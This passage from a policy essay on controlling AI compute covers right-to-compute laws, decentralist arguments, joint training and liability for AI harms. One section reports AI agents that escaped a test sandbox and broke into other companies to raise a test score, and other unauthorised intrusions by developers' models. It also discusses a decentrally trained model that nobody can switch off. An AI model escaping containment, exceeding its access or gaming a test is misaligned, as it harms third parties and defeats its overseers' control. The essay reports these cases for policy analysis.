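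The same case supports a reply. The government had no power to license compute and threatened Anthropic anyway, so refusing to create such a power would not have protected the company, which had to rely on a court. Cloud companies also already keep records of their customers' use, which officials can demand through ordinary legal process. How much a new control adds to the government's power therefore depends on its form. A running total of chip-hours reveals little about what anyone thinks or writes, but a remote off-switch creates a new power.

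Laws can restrict the dangerous forms of compute control. For example, the proposed Chip Security Act rules out a "kill switch". Designers could also divide control over a start switch among several parties. Libertarians can answer that a later Congress may amend the Act once the tracking hardware is in place. This is a good reason to keep enforcement out of the chip itself, but a much weaker objection to requiring reports of a handful of very large training runs.

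An article in Reason instead proposes training AI models to respect liberty by making them "more libertarian". This would still depend on whoever trains the models, and a government that wanted an obedient model could train its own. The same article warns against trusting any individual, company or government to protect liberty indefinitely.

### The right to compute in American law

Some libertarians have tried to turn these arguments into law through a "right to compute", a legal right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Government may restrict this right only on strong grounds. Montana was the first state to enact one. Its governor signed the law on 16 April 2025 (Center for Data Innovation, *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, 2025).

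The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to compute on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That interest must be "of the highest order" in protecting the public and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. This closely follows strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights. ALEC says this standard shifts the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

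The act gives four examples of compelling interests: requiring risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, and preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, so preventing a catastrophe could also count. The act also requires anyone who lets AI make consequential decisions in running critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy. An earlier version would have required a way to shut the system down, and the Mackinac Center mistakenly says that the enacted law still does.

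ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model for other states, copies Montana's test almost word for word. It leaves out the duty to write a risk policy but still lists such policies among the interests that would justify regulation.

New Hampshire considered two right-to-compute measures. CACR 6 would have amended the state constitution so that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". A House committee voted 17–0 against it, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025), and the House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. On the same day the House took up HB 1124, an ordinary bill modelled on ALEC's. In Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*, its sponsor, Keith Ammon, compares logic gates, the basic switches of a computer, to letters of the alphabet. He argues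 that the government should need as strong a reason to forbid a combination of logic gates as to forbid a combination of letters.

According to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), HB 1124 passed the House on 11 March, but the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. Most submissions opposed the bill, with Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counting 96 against and 11 in favour.

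An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of HB 392 on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* listed no vote by the full House as of August. The amended text in the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is weaker than Montana's. It binds state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the legislature. It also defines a compelling interest as one the state cannot achieve "without burdening" lawful computing. Officials would therefore have to show that some burden is unavoidable, which is easier than showing that no lighter burden would work. They would still have to tailor the restriction narrowly.

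Even Montana's law does little to restrain the state's legislature, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute or write an exception to it. CACR 6 would have bound New Hampshire's lawmakers much more firmly, but no member of the committee voted for it.

### Montana's test applied to three rules

If Montana itself adopted three rules on compute, observers could only predict how its courts would judge them, partly because the act is ambiguous. Its test covers restrictions that infringe fundamental rights to property and free expression, but it is unclear whether every restriction on computing infringes those rights.

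**A duty to report training runs of 10^26 FLOP** would probably survive a court challenge. A court might find that the duty restricts nothing, because a developer who files a report can still train the model. If the test did apply, the state could argue that the duty is meant to prevent mass deaths, that it affects only the richest developers, and that few measures are less restrictive. The state would have the most trouble showing that the duty is "demonstrably necessary", because it would need evidence of the danger, and the 2025 biology trial did not find that AI made novices clearly more dangerous.

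If its purpose were to find training runs of 10^26 FLOP, a register of every cluster above 16 chips would probably fail because it covers more clusters than it needs to. Sixteen H100s would take nearly 500 years to complete such a run, so a register that began at several hundred chips would work almost as well and spare many laboratories and businesses. The state could reply that one developer might secretly combine many small clusters. But the developer would need about 500 clusters of 16 chips to finish in a year, and the state could look for that with customer checks or sellers' records. A register confined to Montana would also miss clusters in Idaho. The rule would be easier to defend as part of a worldwide ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, but such a ban would be a matter for the federal government.

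A ban on training AI models at home would almost certainly not survive libertarian objections. It would stop a student from training a program to recognise birds, but would hardly affect the general-purpose models that worry regulators most, because someone with a single H100 would need about 79 years to reach even 10^24 FLOP. Small biological models such as AlphaFold are the exception. For these, a much narrower ban on training with specified hazardous pathogen data might well survive the objections.

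### Whom the laws protect

State laws like Montana's cannot stop the federal government from controlling compute. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Montana's act says it does not pre-empt federal law. The November export rule still applies to chip sellers in Montana, and so would the Chip Security Act or a treaty. The act also does not bind other states, so California can still require reports from its developers. The Center for Data Innovation supports the right-to-compute laws but still wants Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation, which would use federal power to protect developers from the states.

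Critics say that right-to-compute laws mainly benefit companies that build data centres. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports this charge and notes that the legislation appeared as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were spending billions on AI infrastructure. The laws' definitions give the critics some support. Montana's law covers "infrastructure" as well as personal machines, and the government actions it limits include permits. New Hampshire's House passed HB 1124 in the same week that it rejected a one-year moratorium on new data centres and voted 185–156 against a bill for a special electricity rate for very large users.

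Restrictions on data centres are also far more common than restrictions on home computing. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counts moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August 2026, and more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions, which had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. A company with one of those projects could immediately use a right-to-compute law to challenge the restrictions, whereas a hobbyist faces no comparable local ban.

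Montana's act lists nuisances from data centres among the reasons that justify regulation, so a town could still act against noise or polluted water. A rule aimed at a data centre's electricity demand, or at what its customers compute, would be harder to defend under the act.

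## Decentralist objections to concentrated control

A right to compute protects a company's data centre as fully as a student's graphics card. Decentralists gain little from it, because it does not reduce the largest companies' share of compute. They also distrust the stronger forms of central oversight, because whoever runs the oversight may do as much harm as the people being supervised.

### Dangers from the centre

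In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) presents this objection as part of a wider programme. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means that people should develop technologies that protect against attack faster than those that make attacks easier, without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin regards central control as a spectrum, with Bostrom's wearable cameras as an extreme form and the secrecy that lets biotechnology companies resist public scrutiny as a milder one.

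Buterin warns that the centre is "often itself the source of risk" and gives three examples from Covid-19. Government-funded research that made viruses more dangerous may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a political backlash that could last for decades.

Nobody has established where the virus came from, and a laboratory leak would also be a reason to supervise laboratories more strictly. The World Health Organization's mistake is better evidence for the decentralist case, because many health services relied on its advice and so could all make the same mistake at once.

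Whether dispersed judgement is safer depends on how far one mistake can spread. Suppose that an authority has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a particular danger. If it decides for the whole world, there is a 10 percent chance that everybody gets the wrong answer. If ten authorities decide independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is wrong is

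1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

Ten independent authorities are much better than one when a mistake harms only the people who follow the authority that made it, as with advice on masks. They are worse when a single mistake can harm everyone, as when one country permits an experiment that releases a pandemic virus. In practice, authorities copy one another, which makes both differences smaller.

A central rule can also become wrong for everyone as technology changes. Buterin objected that SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, was "overfitted to the present-day situation", though he did not share the common fear that it threatened open-source AI, because its $100 million cost condition exempted all but the largest models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million, far below that threshold. Fifty separate state laws could go out of date just as quickly, although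 one legislature might find a better rule that the others could adopt.

Libertarians dislike regulatory capture mainly because it shuts out competitors. Decentralists also worry that it combines the power of the state with that of the largest companies. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to a political fund that supports President Trump. An AI agency that answered to the White House would be supervising a company whose president is one of Trump's top donors, though the donation does not show that OpenAI received any favour.

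Governments also pressure companies. In an open letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees alleged that American officials were pushing AI developers to abandon ethical limits by making each fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* connects this with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency that could also withhold compute could put more pressure on developers.

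### Exemptions for the military

Buterin thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). He notes that militaries have been willing to do frightening things in biological research and have made mistakes. He also expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it by default.

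The EU AI Act fits this prediction, since it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Buterin is right about where the danger lies, such exemptions remove much of the benefit of oversight, because an agency could refuse a start-up permission for a training run while the defence ministry secretly carried out a larger one.

An unequal rule can still be useful. Buterin himself counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids the others to acquire nuclear weapons. Having few holders may be safer than having many, even if those few are heavily armed.

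Export controls are meant to treat countries unequally. Buterin describes them as based on trusting one's own side and not the other. He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for proposing that the United States gain a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation. If restrictions became necessary, he would apply them equally to everyone. He prefers limits built into hardware, as in his soft pause, because officials would find it harder to exempt a favoured user.

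Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the unequal approach in *Our position on open-weights models*. He worries most that an authoritarian government will use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or to repress its people, so he wants to keep powerful chips out of China. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that this is a fear of the wrong state having the capability and therefore "not a safety argument".

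This criticism is too hasty, because permanent repression would be a disaster whether or not preventing it counts as safety. But it identifies a gap in Amodei's case. Keeping chips from China deals with only part of the danger he describes, since Anthropic itself had to resist the American government over domestic surveillance.

### Where attack is easier than defence

Buterin says that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Somebody may also offer to protect everyone else and use that position to stay in power permanently. Spreading AI widely without building defences could therefore lead to the concentration of power that decentralists fear.

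He directs this warning at people who want decentralised AI but pay too little attention to defence. They may prevent the dictatorship they worry about, but they have no good answer to recurring catastrophe or to AI systems taking power from humans altogether.

This concession makes his case depend on the kind of attack. Defenders can repair software much faster than they can produce a vaccine, and more people with good tools may find software flaws sooner. Decentralisation is therefore easier to justify for models that can only help with computer attacks than for models that can help design a pathogen. General-purpose models may do both, and their developers cannot distribute only the safer ability unless they can reliably remove the other.

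### Naam's case for many competing AIs

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, is more confident that dispersal is safer. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on the perfect design of one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources. People in the Plural world could check one another, and no single failure would affect everybody.

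Naam admits that this world would have accidents and malicious users. He argues that excessive concentration of power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He concludes that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to concentrate AI.

In a November interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) compares AI to the printing press and the internet and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI called for full control of the presses to stop them from spreading serious evils. Naam thinks the pope had good reason to fear for the Church's power, but not for the public. He considers several competing companies with closed models much safer than one laboratory, and sees open-weight models as further protection against monopoly. He also proposes that developers use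 one another's AIs to check their own.

Naam expects software break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do, but he believes software defence will have the advantage in the long run. The comparison with printing is also limited, because a printed manual only tells a reader how to do something, whereas an AI agent can do part of the work.

Most actual proposals for oversight fall outside the choice between Singleton and Plural. For example, a requirement to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP is compatible with any number of competing developers. Naam's historical argument is strongest against a single international project that bars competitors, and weak against a public register of chips.

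Naam says that to change his mind, he would need to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". People disagree about whether that condition holds. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, compares the risk to aliens landing tomorrow. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By Naam's test, someone who accepted even the lower range should favour tighter control.

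His test is also too narrow to settle the argument for central oversight. If a model helped a dozen people start a pandemic that killed a billion, the model would not have acted by itself and humanity would survive, but advocates of oversight want to prevent this kind of harm.

### Models that their trainers own together

Even when companies compete, ownership stays with those who can afford the chips. Toth and Oprisa warn in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". Their method lets each participant train one part of a model without holding the rest, but they have so far trained only small models with it.

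Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, which later organised the Pluralis-8B run, develops the political case further in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He proposes that many participants train a model together and receive shares in proportion to the computing they contribute. These shares would entitle them to use the model or sell access to it. Extracting a complete copy would take at least as much computing as training the model again.

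Long argues that this would reduce risk in several ways:

- No company could decide alone what a widely used model teaches, for example when schoolchildren ask an AI tutor about oligopolies.
- Small countries could help to shape a frontier model without paying for all of it.
- Users could examine the training data and methods, which companies now keep secret.
- A malicious user could not obtain the parameters and remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.
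- Developers would have less reason to race if cooperation produced a better model than any of them could build alone.

Long goes too far in claiming that public training methods would remove all danger of hidden faults. People who know what a model was trained on still cannot predict everything it will do, and Long himself warns that dishonest participants might try to alter the model.

The claim about racing depends on the network becoming larger than any company. Long relies on a comparison with Bitcoin, whose machines used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. That is roughly 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts that 350,000 H100s would draw. But Bitcoin's machines cannot train models, and Pluralis-8B had the capacity of only about 40 H100s. A network that small would not change how the largest developers behave.

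Joint ownership may not disperse much power either, since each participant's share would depend on how much computing it contributed. Long concedes that participants with more hardware would have more influence, and large data centres could also join. If every owner of AI chips contributed in proportion to its hardware, the five companies that own most AI compute would hold 71 percent of the model. A network could cap each participant's vote, but it would then need to stop one company from posing as many participants.

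Long calls the "No-Off Problem" the main long-term risk of his proposal. The model keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold it. If 5 percent of the network is enough, 95 percent of the participants could leave without stopping it. Those who stayed would keep earning money, and a persuasive model might recruit replacements.

Outsiders might sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting bad work. This would be possible if the network made participants pay a deposit and checked only some of their contributions, because a wealthy government could afford to lose the deposits. Perfect checking would protect the network from ordinary saboteurs but also remove this emergency measure. Long thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

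### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. In his interview with Kaplan, Mounk adds that many agents coordinated with one another. Anthropic has also disclosed unauthorised intrusions by its models, and a large developer's agents entered a Medicare portal.

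The agents in these incidents belonged to some of the richest AI developers, not to a fanatic or an unknown group with a hidden cluster. These developers employ safety researchers and have reputations to protect, and an authority that watched only for small or malicious actors would have overlooked them. As Mishcon de Reya points out, the Hugging Face break-in involved no open-weight models, so keeping models closed did not prevent it.

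The incidents strengthen the case for supervising large developers, but not necessarily through their chips. A compute register could have identified OpenAI as a developer worth inspecting, but that was already widely known. The failure was in how the company contained its agents during a test. Inspecting test environments and requiring prompt reports of escapes would address this more directly than a cap on training. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the reported behaviour a "warning shot".

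Decentralists can fairly say that this danger came from the centre. A public project with a monopoly might have had the same escape and more reason to hide it, particularly if it belonged to an army. But OpenAI could also act afterwards. Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. Nobody could do that for a model that thousands of strangers were running.

The incidents also provide little evidence of what small actors would do with equally capable agents, because few small actors have had access to them. The intrusions did not cause anything close to mass harm, and Kaplan saw no reason in them to worry about human extinction. They do show that large developers can lose control of their agents. This is enough to justify oversight of those developers, but it does not support a particular estimate of the worst case.

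### Two open letters

Within four days in July 2026, members of the AI industry published letters that seem to ask for opposite things:

| | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 July | 28 July |
| Signatories | 25 companies and organisations at first, more than 270 by 3 August | About 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies at first, 1,324 by 2 August |
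| Prominent names | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX | Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta |
| Request to government | Avoid premature restrictions on open models; widen access to compute; pay for shared datasets and testing tools | Support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development |
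| Notable absence | Anthropic | SpaceX, which now includes xAI |

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version of the letter on open weights that Microsoft published, argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. It also says the law should treat distillation as a normal technique unless somebody uses it unlawfully. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance. American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using such models.

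In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI developers worry that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They say competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask for a pause. They wanted governments to create the means for one before it became urgent.

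According to a count that TheZvi reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed this letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI itself endorsed the letter and also signed the one on open weights.

The company's two positions are compatible, because governments could slow the creation of more powerful models and still let anyone download existing ones. One OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* even hopes for a future with many superintelligent AIs. But the two positions could conflict if open-weight models stayed only a few months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight developers would catch up during a slowdown unless it applied to them too, and publishing their results would spread the new abilities.

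*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, published by the left-wing news site Truthout, criticises both letters for leaving ownership unchanged. A hospital with an open-weight model can leave one AI supplier, but it may still run the model on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's computers and Nvidia's chips. All four companies signed the letter on open weights. The article also warns that frontier AI companies could make themselves indispensable to the officials who write rules for pacing frontier development.

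A good decentralist criticism of open weights as a complete solution is that they disperse copies of a model while production stays concentrated, and the public still depends on developers continuing to publish. Long predicted in 2024 that companies would stop giving away such expensive models. Kimi K3 shows that some had not stopped by mid-2026, but a developer could change its policy with its next model.

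*Pacing the Frontier* poses a different problem for decentralists because it does not specify who would control the means of slowing development. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed it, thinks an agreement could begin with only the United States and China. Concentrated ownership makes such an agreement easier because officials have fewer developers to persuade and inspect, while successful decentralised training would make it harder.

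### Whether wider access makes attacks or defence easier

Supporters of oversight reply that more holders mean more chances of misuse, as the many-actors arithmetic shows. The signatories of the open-weights letter answer that wider access also creates more defenders. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but doubts that defenders will always benefit more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help somebody quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defence would take years.

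As head of a company that sells access to closed models, Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument. He nevertheless opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to use them for crime and a ban would mainly protect companies like his from competition. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, exempting the less capable models of start-ups and universities. Tests could provide evidence on whether a particular release favours attackers, which general arguments about openness cannot settle.

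### Conflict between many AIs

Competition could also be dangerous even if nobody misused an AI. Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that superintelligent AIs with different goals might fight wars, take revenge, or threaten one another with terrible suffering and then carry out the threats. This is speculative, but it casts doubt on Naam's expectation that different AIs will keep one another in check, since two AIs strong enough to restrain each other could also harm everyone else by fighting.

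Michael Dickens wants governments to pause frontier AI development, but sketches a fallback plan for spreading AI widely. Everyone would first receive a capable personal AI that was not superintelligent. Developers would then improve it in small steps, giving everyone each new version before starting on the next. Each step would be small enough that the new version could not defeat all the older ones together, so a developer that kept an improvement for itself would risk a conflict it could not win.

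A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that a developer holds a fraction f of the world's computing power and that its new AI uses each chip k times as effectively as everyone else's. If strength is simply computing multiplied by effectiveness, the developer is stronger than the rest combined when

k × f > 1 − f, or k > (1 − f) ÷ f

To match everyone else combined, a developer with 10 percent of compute would need an AI nine times as effective as theirs, but one with 40 percent would need an AI only 1.5 times as effective. Steps in AI effectiveness must therefore be smaller where ownership of compute is more concentrated. Even then, everyone else would have to notice the danger and act together.

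Dickens gives his plan perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of preventing a developer from keeping the best AI for itself, and doubts that it would help if attack were easier than defence. The plan would also need a binding treaty, monitoring of chips and a way to shut down data centres if a party broke the treaty. Decentralists who want to keep power balanced during rapid progress could therefore need many of the controls they distrust, though they could still insist that several rival parties share authority over them.

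### Copies that nobody can recall

Developers cannot take back published parameters, and the open-weights letter acknowledges that modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse. When developers are unsure how dangerous a model is, this favours testing it first, because they can still publish it later.

Delaying a model's release deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of its use. Concentrated power can also be impossible to reverse. A government or company that used superior AI to remove its rivals might never face another election or competitor, and publishing its model afterwards would be too late. It is therefore unreasonable to treat indefinite secrecy as the safe choice.

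Testing before publication would have to cover every country with a capable developer. Amodei accepts that the Chinese government would have to take part, and thinks it might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons.

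## Liability, defence and resilience as alternatives to a gatekeeper

A compulsory test can stop a dangerous model only if somebody has the power to refuse permission. The fifth premise in the case for central oversight is that this power is necessary because no decentralised means of prevention is enough. Yet courts, insurers, software companies and health services already prevent much harm without controlling access to compute. The premise is true only if these institutions would fail to prevent the harms that powerful AI might make possible.

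### Who would pay

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, gives people a reason to avoid causing it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers now impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and that regulators know too little about frontier models to write good safety rules in advance. Liability would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that no rule yet requires.

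Vitalik Buterin considers users the most natural group to hold liable, since they decide what an AI does, but a user may be poor or anonymous. He would therefore also accept making developers and deployers (companies that offer a model as a service) liable, since they have more money and can make the model safer. His most unusual suggestion is to hold people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment in the course of a catastrophe. Every company with a data centre or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it, and a victim could sue even if nobody had identified the attacker.

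### Developers who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose that a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A developer with only $10 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so it expects to pay

0.001 × $10 million = $10,000

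or a thousandth of the expected harm. It may therefore go ahead with a project that does more harm than good, and it has little reason to make the project safer.

A simple version of Shavell's model shows how little. Let x be the amount spent on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the loss and y the developer's assets. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)L, but a developer who cares only about its own money minimises x + p(x)y. For illustration, suppose that every $1 million of precautions halves the probability:

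p(x) = 0.001 × 2^(−x), with x in millions of dollars

The total cost is then lowest when the developer spends about $2.8 million, which reduces the probability to about 1 in 7,000. But the developer with $10 million in assets would lower its expected payment by only $5,000 by spending the first $1 million, so it spends nothing. It would need more than $1.4 billion in assets for liability to give it a reason to spend anything.

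This calculation assumes strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, a developer who has taken proper care pays nothing, which makes care more worthwhile. In the example, a developer would spend the full $2.8 million once its assets passed about $3.7 billion. Under strict liability, it would spend that much only if it could pay the whole $10 billion. But a negligence rule requires courts to decide what proper care is, and Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He prefers strict liability, which avoids that question but has less effect on developers with few assets.

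### Insurance and damages for near misses

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law made the developer insure against the whole $10 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million without precautions, or about $1.4 million if the developer spent $2.8 million on precautions. Taking the precautions would therefore save the developer almost $6 million overall, regardless of its assets.

Insurance premiums can encourage a developer to take precautions only if the insurer can observe them. Otherwise, the premium is the same whether or not the developer takes them, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take care. Shavell expects insurers to find physical safety devices easier to check than behaviour. An insurer could probably verify that a developer stores a model's parameters securely, but would find it much harder to judge whether the model will behave well after release.

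The law could instead require developers to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this would exclude people who could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. A $10 billion minimum would favour the largest AI companies, which is what decentralists fear.

Weil wants the amount of compulsory insurance to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer who could neither persuade an insurer to cover a model nor raise enough capital to cover it alone would not be allowed to deploy it. This is in effect a licence granted by competing insurers instead of a single agency. Because the requirement applies at deployment, it would come too late for a model that escaped during testing.

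No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars, so Weil proposes that courts charge developers for near misses. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial and uses deception to recruit people. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for which the developer owes $10 million in compensation. If the jury also finds that deploying this AI carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is

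0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

and each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Large developers could pay this, so they would have a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that they could never pay for.

The award would have to be larger still if most risky deployments never produced a near miss. If only one in ten did, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil concedes that his proposal does not work well if warning signs are unlikely. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In Weil's example, they would have to multiply it by 200. A jury would also be guessing at the 0.2 percent. Weil has a good answer to this objection, which is that a regulator has to make the same guess before anything has gone wrong.

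The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resemble the cases Weil has in mind, because the known damage was limited but the containment failure was serious. Such liability could influence a company like OpenAI, which has much to lose.

### Attackers who do not expect to be found

Liability is unlikely to deter a person planning mass murder. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who cannot pay from "disappearing" defendants, whom nobody brings to court. A malicious actor may be both. A group that has $10 million, causes $10 billion of harm and has a one in ten chance of facing a court would lose $1 million on average, and it wants to cause the harm. It would not buy insurance for its plan, and a court cannot make it pay for a near miss without knowing who it is.

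Liability can prevent such attacks only if it falls on someone other than the attacker. Shavell notes that this helps if the other party has assets and can control what the attacker does. A closed-model developer meets both conditions, but an open-weight developer gives up control when it publishes the parameters. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. The surest way for a company to avoid that risk would be not to publish its strongest models, so liability could act as an unofficial ban on publishing them.

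Such a ban would have gaps. An American court would have trouble collecting damages from a Chinese developer, and Weil doubts that a treaty to enforce foreign judgments is feasible. He also accepts that companies may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a state.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, offers a more general way to choose between liability and regulation. He compares how much regulators and private parties know about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about the risk than regulators do, which favours liability, but likely attackers are poor and anonymous, which favours regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone.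 This supports some regulation of AI, though not necessarily of compute.

### Defences downstream of the model

Another approach is to strengthen defences so that attacks fail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that whether an AI's work is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or for phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training give better protection, and they also work against phishing emails written without AI.

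Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two strategies. Non-proliferation tries to limit how many people have powerful AI, with measures such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. Resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. They reject non-proliferation for most purposes because malicious actors can ignore licences and the cost of training keeps falling. They also think it creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on a few permitted models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses it, much as computer worms once spread among machines running Microsoft Windows.

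In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that a short delay could be useful if defenders spent it preparing. They say governments have done so little to build resilience because it needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order.

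That explanation also weakens their case, because if governments are bad at building resilience, its theoretical advantages will not protect anybody in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make a related criticism in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to start improving itself rapidly within 2 to 10 years, which would leave little time to prepare. They also argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the cautious institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor studied. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

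*AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier inventions but suggests that their policy conclusions may still be right, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous when AI is advancing quickly.

### Attack and defence in 2026

Cyber security offers the best evidence so far, because attackers and defenders already use AI heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automated searches for software flaws would tend to favour defenders, who can examine their own systems first. In Project Glasswing, defenders at about 50 organisations used Anthropic's Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month, according to TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, an article by the head of a security company. By comparison, the public register of software flaws grew by about 48,000 entries of all severities in 2025.

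Finding a software flaw protects nobody until a programmer has written a fix and users have installed it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this as a queue in which each flaw attracts more attackers while it waits for repair. In the model, finding flaws and repairing them are separate bottlenecks, so defenders who speed up only one can still fall behind.

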